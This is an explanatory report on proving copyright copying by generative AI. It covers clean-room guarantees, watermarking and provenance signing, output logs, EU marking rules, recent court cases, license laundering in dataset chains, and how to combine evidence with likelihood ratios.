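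Training provides clean-room protection if every blameless user's chance of copying any copyrighted work with the real model is at most κ. This limit covers everything the user does with the model, including sending many prompts and editing the answers.

The definition deliberately excludes rewriting on request. The site owner who pasted in the reporter's water-contract article would have produced a copy with any model, so he bears some of the blame. No precaution in training can prevent this kind of laundering, because the user supplies the source in the prompt.

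Differential privacy provides clean-room protection if the training data is what Cohen calls "golden", meaning that at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. For example, the data could include the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. This condition is much stricter than deduplication, because two items can share protected expression without a program detecting the similarity. Buying licenses for the additional items doesn't help, since licensed copies can also lead a model to reproduce the original.

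If *N* is the number of copyrighted works from which the training data derives, Cohen proves that

κ = (*e*^ε*N* + 1)β + *N*δ

is enough. Take ε = 5, δ = 0 and 20,000 works. If a user's β is one in a billion, her risk with the real model is at most 0.3%. If it is one in a million, the limit is above 100% and tells her nothing. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could reach a β somewhere between these two values, but nobody can measure it, including the user.

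Cohen's example understates how small β must be. For 200,000 works and ε = 5, Cohen says that someone writing a wedding toast, who can accept a 10% risk, needs a β of about one in a million. The formula gives about three in a billion. The example seems to have left out *e*^ε, which is about 148.

The formula probably overstates the risk, because it adds up the chances of copying every work in the data, including works unrelated to what the user is writing. Even so, the conditions rule out most large models. Cohen considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and thinks one large enough for pretraining is hopeless. A developer could fine-tune an existing model on golden data, but the guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data, not the books used in pretraining.

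Cohen also suggests a simpler promise, that the developer would pay for any infringement if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts for both sides could search the data to check how often the work appeared, without judging the user's state of mind.

### Watermarking text

The most common kind of text watermark changes how a chatbot picks its words. Before each token, the program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

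Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. If a text contains 80, the chance of getting that many by luck is about two in a million. If another model then rewrites the text and replaces half of the tokens, the 100 surviving tokens include about 40 green ones and the 100 new ones about 25, for a total of 65. An unmarked text would reach that number about 1% of the time, which is too often to support an accusation. In practice, the count usually falls further, because changing one token also changes the lists for the tokens that follow it.

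These calculations treat tokens as independent, which they aren't in real writing. A developer should therefore set its threshold by testing texts that it knows should not be flagged.

A watermark of this kind also disappears if someone steals the weights and runs them without the watermarking program. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek's *WoE Wrote It?* (August 2026) describes a watermark built into the weights of mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each token through only a few. The researchers trained three secretly chosen experts to favor tokens on a secret green list. To test a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model, finds the places where those experts were active, and counts the green tokens that follow.

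At a target false positive rate of 1%, the test caught an average of 92.5% of marked texts from eight models, using 300 tokens of each text. With only 100 tokens it caught about half. For two of the models, the researchers also tried changing the text or training another model on it:

| Text | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| As the marked model wrote it | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| After another model paraphrased it | 34.9% | 57.0% |
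| Written by a second model trained on the marked model's text | 79.2% | 81.1% |

The test flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts that had been paraphrased the same way, so a positive result on a reworded text is still useful evidence. A negative result is only weak evidence that the text is unmarked. The bottom row is relevant when one model is trained on another's outputs. The mark can show that this happened, but not which books the earlier model was trained on.

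Te Lintelo and colleagues also show how a developer could understate its false positive rate. When they set the threshold using only unmarked text from the same model, the test for OLMoE wrongly flagged 4.7% of human writing, although the target was 1%. They avoided this by also using human text, text from another model, and text from a fine-tuned version of the same model.

### Signing images, audio and video

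A signed provenance record is attached to a file and describes how the file was made or edited. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The program that makes the file computes an exact hash of it, adds the hash to the record, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then check that the hash matches the file and that the key belongs to a trusted organization.

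A valid record is very strong evidence that the holder of the key signed the record's statement about that exact file. The statement can still be false if the signer lied or someone stole the key. If a file has no record, that is almost no evidence of anything, because taking a screenshot or uploading the file to social media can remove the record.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, compared C2PA with three watermarks on generated images, audio and video. They set the thresholds for a false positive rate of 0.1% and report these detection rates:

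| Scheme | Unchanged file | Cropped or re-encoded | Passed through another generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Signature | 97.8% | 64.3% | 38.9% |
| Tree Ring | 97.3% | 71.8% | 52.3% |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.3% | 86.2% | 67.1% |

The zeros for C2PA are expected, since re-encoding separates the record from the file. The other figures need caution, because the paper gives conflicting sizes for its test set (2,400 items in one place and 2,000 for each type of media in another) and reports using public copies of generators that are closed, such as OpenAI's Sora. Still, it makes sense to use both methods, because a watermark can survive some changes that remove a signed record, and a record can hold much more information than a watermark. People can deliberately remove either one.

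### Keeping a log of outputs

A developer can also keep a record of its model's outputs, or fingerprints of them, and let people search that record for a suspect text. If the record includes embeddings as well as exact hashes, people can find lightly edited outputs.

These methods differ in whether they can identify the source:

| Evidence | What a match shows | Can it identify the source? |
|---|---|---|
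| Watermark | The output probably came from a model with that mark | No |
| Signed record | The key holder made this statement about this file | Only if the record names it |
| Log of outputs | The service produced this text, and when | No |
| Log of prompts and outputs | The same, and what the user supplied | Yes, if it was in the prompt |

In the water-contract case, a watermark would at most identify the company whose chatbot wrote the other site's version. An output log might also show that the chatbot wrote it two hours after the reporter's article appeared, which would support her account. The prompt would prove her account, because it would contain her article.

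But prompts also contain medical questions, confidential contracts and unpublished research. If a service kept them all indefinitely, a hacker or a government could get them. Even an output log can expose someone. For example, an employer might search the log for the text of an anonymous complaint and learn when the author used the chatbot.

*Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026), a submission by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, suggests that information about the tools and models used and the order of operations should be mandatory, and that information that leads back to individuals or original source files should be protected by default.

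That seems a sensible rule for records attached to public files, though it excludes the information the reporter needs. A developer could reduce the conflict by storing only fingerprints of outputs long term, deleting prompts after a short period, and never revealing an account name to someone who searches. The reporter would then have to complain quickly and ask the company to preserve the prompt. None of this helps if the site owner ran an open-weight model on his own computer, where no company keeps a log.

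### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark outputs in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the start date depends on when a system reached the market. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reports that the later deadline passed on December 2, so the duty now covers both older and newer systems.

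| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Systems placed on the market from this date must mark their outputs |
| December 2, 2026 | Older systems must do so too |
| February 2, 2027 | Signatories of a voluntary code must make their detection tools work together |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Content in circulation before August 2 doesn't need a mark, as COBALT notes, so a file may be unmarked because it is old.

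The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Google has signed it, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). Kaamel, a third-party site, reports that Anthropic plans to use text watermarks and file metadata for Claude, starting with new models.

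The code generally requires both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text needs only one mark because metadata doesn't stay attached to it. Lewis Silkin's *The EU's new AI labelling rules* (2026) says the watermark is required for free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Many short posts will therefore have no mark.

IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, explains that fingerprinting and logging are optional under the code. But one rule in the code can help trace a source. When a user gives a system a file with marks in its metadata, the company has to keep them in the output where technically feasible. A signed press photograph could therefore keep its record after an AI edit. The rule would not help the reporter, whose pasted article has no metadata.

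Signatories must also let people check for their marks for free. However, PLMJ says that only specialists will have access to watermark detection for text, because it is less reliable. Kaamel lists regulators, media organizations and researchers as examples of such specialists, so a newspaper might get access where a novelist could not.

Article 50(4) separately requires those who publish AI-generated material to label deepfakes, as well as AI-written or AI-altered text that informs the public about matters of public interest. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes an exception for publishers that review the text and take editorial responsibility for it. If the copied water-contract article had appeared on a European site, its owner might have avoided the label by properly reviewing the chatbot's version first.

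## Using records, licenses and test results as proof

If the reporter obtains the prompt that contained her article, she can prove where the other site's version came from. Whether she can also win a lawsuit depends on her claim, because different claims require different proof.

### What each claim requires

A copyright claimant has to show access and substantial similarity. Mukherjee and Chang explain that access normally means only a reasonable possibility that the defendant saw the work, and courts often infer it when a work is widely available online. If two works are so alike that independent creation is implausible, courts can infer access from the likeness alone. Training cases can be harder, since a developer may call the resemblance a coincidence and insist on proof that the work was in its training data. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the judge let an artist's claim proceed after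 she found her works through a website that searches image training sets.

For most creative works, American courts ask whether an ordinary person would see the same overall appeal in the original and the alleged copy. The EU's highest court has held that copying eleven words could infringe if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. In a 2020 case about a Led Zeppelin song, the Ninth Circuit ruled that strong evidence of access to the original doesn't reduce the similarity a claimant has to show. So even with the prompt, the reporter would still have to show that the site's owner took protected expression from her article.

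Other claims have different requirements:

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | The reporter's position |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The defendant copied protected expression | Uncertain, because facts aren't protected |
| Plagiarism | Someone used her words or ideas without credit | Strong |
| Trade secret | She took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the defendant misappropriated it | Hopeless, because she published the article |
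| License or contract | The defendant broke a term that bound him | Depends on her newspaper's terms of use |

Employers, publishers and universities usually handle plagiarism, so the reporter may have nobody to complain to if the other site's owner doesn't care. Giving credit would resolve a plagiarism complaint, but it wouldn't excuse copyright infringement.

License claims often turn into copyright claims. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Milan court ruling that breaking an open-source license's terms ended the license retroactively, so selling the software became infringement. That reasoning applies only if code was copied, so the chardet dispute was about copying as well as licensing.

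### What courts have relied on

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over pirated books it had downloaded. The court held in 2025 that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Ertan and colleagues point out that the decision relied entirely on documents and company admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behavior. The most important evidence therefore concerned how Anthropic got the books, and the plaintiffs didn't need to show that Claude could recite them.

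Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval to the settlement on July 20, 2026. The court had earlier postponed preliminary approval until the parties submitted a detailed list of the works covered, and it asked what documentary proof each work would need. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms are appealing their exclusion from the attorney fees, a dispute that does not concern the books.

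In November 2025, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, won a case against OpenAI in a Munich court, using ChatGPT's output as evidence. ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, because they were too long and complex to match by chance. Researchers use similar reasoning when they require a match of at least 50 tokens. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026.

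By then the same court had also ruled largely in GEMA's favor against Suno, whose model generates music, though that ruling isn't final either. The case involved six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted that it had used "Forever Young", among others, during development. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno has to pay damages, while *KI-Urteil* says the question isn't finally settled. Both may be right if the court found Suno liable but left the amount open.

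Getty Images had less success in Britain against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim in 2025, ruling that the model's weights didn't store copies of Getty's pictures. The Munich court had treated memorized lyrics in the weights as copies, so the two courts seem to disagree about the law, although they had different evidence about what the models stored. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, which doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

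Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. The court doesn't have to follow such advice but usually does, so a model's outputs may soon matter more across the EU.

#### Claims over removed copyright notices

Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or a license notice, from a work. Laundered content usually loses this information, so the law seems to suit these cases, but *Section 1202(b) and AI* (2025) lists several obstacles. The owner has to prove that the notice existed, that the defendant removed it, and what the defendant knew. Some courts also require the copy to be identical to the original.

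*Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) reads Section 1202(b) as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its notice too. The Ninth Circuit read it more narrowly in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, the programmers' suit over Copilot, because it regarded the outputs as new code with no notice to remove. Judge Miller (2026) noted that the complaint included examples of "essentially verbatim" copies and accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury. They still lost on this claim, so even good evidence of extraction may not help an owner who relies on Section 1202(b). The appeal did not cover the programmers' two claims for breach of contract.

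In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomes the ruling as a defense of a narrow law. His organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had filed a brief urging that result.

The ruling doesn't settle whether a developer breaks the law by stripping notices from works before training on them, because the programmers had forfeited that theory. It is probably the better theory, since a developer that deletes license headers while preparing its data removes them from existing copies. The best evidence would be the program that prepared the data. But owners have struggled with such claims so far. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed an artist's claim over notices on art used in training but let the artist revise it.

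Music publishers claim that Anthropic removed copyright notices, and Anthropic told the judge in that case about the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Doe v. GitHub* a day after it came out. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) says the publishers also want a ruling that Anthropic infringed 499 sets of lyrics, both in training and in Claude's output. Anthropic argues that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, and that the publishers lack evidence of market harm. The judge had not ruled on any of this by October 17, four days before the scheduled hearing.

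### What a license label proves

A developer may defend itself by pointing to the license on a dataset or model it used. To test how far people can rely on these license labels, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. The datasets and models were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, and the applications were on GitHub.

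They found that 62.3% of the chains pass through at least one item with no known license. Someone who publishes work without a license normally keeps all rights to it, so a later label can't supply the missing permission. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of pictures for training image-recognition models, has no declared license. It feeds 243 models, 208 of which have a known license, and through them 1,709 applications.

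The researchers call this license laundering, a term that also covers replacing one kind of license with another. Of the 87,639 chains with a known license at every step, 37.5% dropped at least one kind of license. Permissive licenses remained from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Share-alike licenses, which require adapted versions to keep the same terms, remained in only 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7%.

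The text-embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, used in 1,656 applications, carries a permissive license. But nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no license, and three have share-alike terms.

The 62.3% is a share of chains, and a few popular datasets appear in many of them. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset was used to train a licensed model. The study also covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and it counts vague labels such as "other" as unknown.

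Jewitt and colleagues compared license labels rather than legal rights. Courts haven't settled whether a model is a derivative of everything in its training data, and a developer doesn't need a license for training that is fair use. A changed label is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke a license.

A clear license label doesn't prove that the publisher had any rights to give. Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library, yet it circulated under the MIT license. An examiner should trace each permission back to someone who owned the work. Developers who trusted the label might use it to argue that they didn't know the books were pirated, but the label wasn't valid permission to copy them.

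### Training on another model's outputs

The records become less useful when a developer trains on text that another model wrote. Suppose company A trains a model on a pirated copy of the lighthouse novel and has it write ten million short stories. Company B licenses the stories and trains its own model on them. If the novelist obtained all of B's records, she would find no copy of her book and no record of downloading it from a pirate site. B's staff could truthfully testify that they had never had the book.

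If one of the stories repeated three pages of the novel, B's model might still have learned them. Copying a copy can infringe too, and Mukherjee and Chang compare this to selling DVDs pressed from a pirated master. But the novelist would have to show that the pages passed through A's model, so she would need A's records as well. A may not be a party to her lawsuit, or may have kept no records.

B could also derive its model from A's without a collection of stories in between. It could start from A's weights, merge them with another model's, or train its own model to imitate A's, which is called distillation. In each case, B's own training data might contain nothing by the novelist.

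Mukherjee and Chang argue that developers can maintain quality along a long chain of models by filtering the outputs and using feedback from people or other models. Without these steps, a model trained only on its predecessor's outputs tends to get worse. Their scenario is therefore feasible, though this doesn't show how much of any particular book would survive.

### A proposal to shift the burden of proof

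In January 2026, Mukherjee and Chang proposed making developers prove where such models came from. They borrow an idea from American criminal procedure, "fruit of the poisonous tree", under which courts exclude evidence that police obtained through an illegal search. It would work as follows in the novelist's case:

1. A court rules that A infringed copyright by training its model, and that fair use doesn't excuse it.
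2. The novelist shows that B's model derives mainly from A's outputs or weights.
3. The court then presumes that B's model is tainted.
4. B can rebut this by proving that it used independent, lawful sources, or that it has rebuilt the model or removed A's influence.
5. If B can't, the court chooses a remedy, such as a royalty, an order to disable part of the model or, in exceptional cases, destruction of the model.

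The main argument for the proposal is that B has the records and the novelist doesn't. American patent law has a similar rule. If a patent owner can't find out how a rival made a product, but makes a strong enough initial case that the rival used the patented process, the rival has to prove that it used a different one.

B would first hand over its licenses, lists of its training files and its model's version history. If these didn't settle the matter, a neutral expert could test the model under seal. Mukherjee and Chang would accept membership inference only as supporting evidence, which is sensible because rewriting easily defeats it.

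#### Objections

Critics may say the rule would discourage innovation, especially at small companies that can't afford to document everything or rebuild a model. Mukherjee and Chang answer that it would apply only after a court found infringement, and that a company could often replace one component rather than the whole model. They also argue that today's uncertainty and enormous lawsuits may deter small companies more than a clear rule would.

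Another objection is that the rule would weaken fair use, because even a highly original use by B couldn't excuse A's infringement. Mukherjee and Chang accept this limit, since otherwise one legitimate use at the end of a chain could excuse every illegal step before it. They also acknowledge legal scholar Mark Lemley's warning that a strict rule could punish valuable products that don't themselves infringe.

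The first step would also rarely be met in practice, because large cases often settle, as *Bartz* did, and a settlement leaves no final judgment for the next author to use. The second step requires evidence about B's training, which the novelist lacked from the start, although a court could order B to disclose it. The presumption applies to the whole model, so B might be liable to the novelist even if nothing from her book had passed through A's stories.

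The proposal is therefore more convincing as a rule about who must produce records than about who is liable. No court appears to have adopted it.

### What developers already have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The law allows a provider to describe its main sources in narrative form, so the summary doesn't have to name the novelist's book. She might still learn from it that a company used a particular collection of books, and she could check whether that collection includes her novel.

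Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether the datasets contain copyrighted material and whether the developer used synthetic data. In the story of the two companies, the novelist could learn from a disclosure of synthetic data that she needed to look for another model behind B's. The U.S. Copyright Office has discussed transparency but hasn't recommended a federal requirement.

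These summaries can help an owner decide whom to sue and what to request, but they don't prove that a developer used a particular work. Once a lawsuit begins, a court can order the developer to produce far more detailed records, as happened in *Bartz*.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

An examiner often has several pieces of evidence, none conclusive on its own, and can combine them with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance if the claim is false.

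Suppose the claim is that a developer trained on the lighthouse novel. Before looking at the evidence, the novelist's expert puts the odds at 1 to 4, a 20% chance. She then finds records showing that the developer downloaded a library containing the book. If such records would exist in 50% of cases in which a developer had used a book and 10% of those in which it hadn't, the ratio is 5. Next she extracts a long passage. If that would happen in 40% of the first group and 2% of the second, the ratio is 20. She multiplies the odds by each ratio:

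1/4 × 5 × 20 = 25

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance that the developer used the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Access records | 5 | 5 to 4 | 56% |
| Extraction as well | 20 | 25 to 1 | 96% |

The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. If the expert had begun at 1 to 99, the same evidence would have brought her only to 100 to 99, or about 50%. The ratios are only as reliable as the figures used to calculate them, so she should take those figures from tests on comparable books where possible. The 96% is the chance that the developer trained on the novel, and whether that training was fair use is a separate question.

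#### Why the same signal counts only once

Multiplying is valid only if, once we know whether the developer used the book, learning about the access records wouldn't change the chance of extraction. This is roughly true here, because the records come from the developer's files and the extraction comes from its model.

It isn't true of two tests that measure the same thing. Loss and Min-K%, for example, both use the probabilities that the model gives to the words of a text. Suppose an expert tries them on 1,000 books that a developer used and 1,000 that it didn't. Each test flags 300 of the used books and 50 of the others, so each has a ratio of 6. The ratio for a book that both tests flag depends on how much the tests overlap:

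| How the tests behave | Used books flagged by both | Other books flagged by both | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| They err independently | 90 | 2.5 (expected) | 36 |
| They mostly flag the same books | 270 | 40 | 6.75 |
| They always flag the same books | 300 | 50 | 6 |

An expert who started at odds of 1 to 4 and multiplied them by 6 for each of two tests would report odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. If the tests mostly flag the same books, the correct probability is about 63%, barely more than the 60% she would get from one test.

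In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor multiplied the probabilities of several traits, including a beard and a mustache, to get odds of 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction, partly because the calculation wrongly treated the traits as independent, when many men with beards also have mustaches.

Extraction and a loss test also overlap, because a passage that a model can reproduce verbatim almost always has a low loss. If the novelist's expert has already extracted a passage, a loss test on it would add little. She would do better to look for a different kind of evidence, such as an invoice, a message between engineers or a file list from the company that supplied the data.
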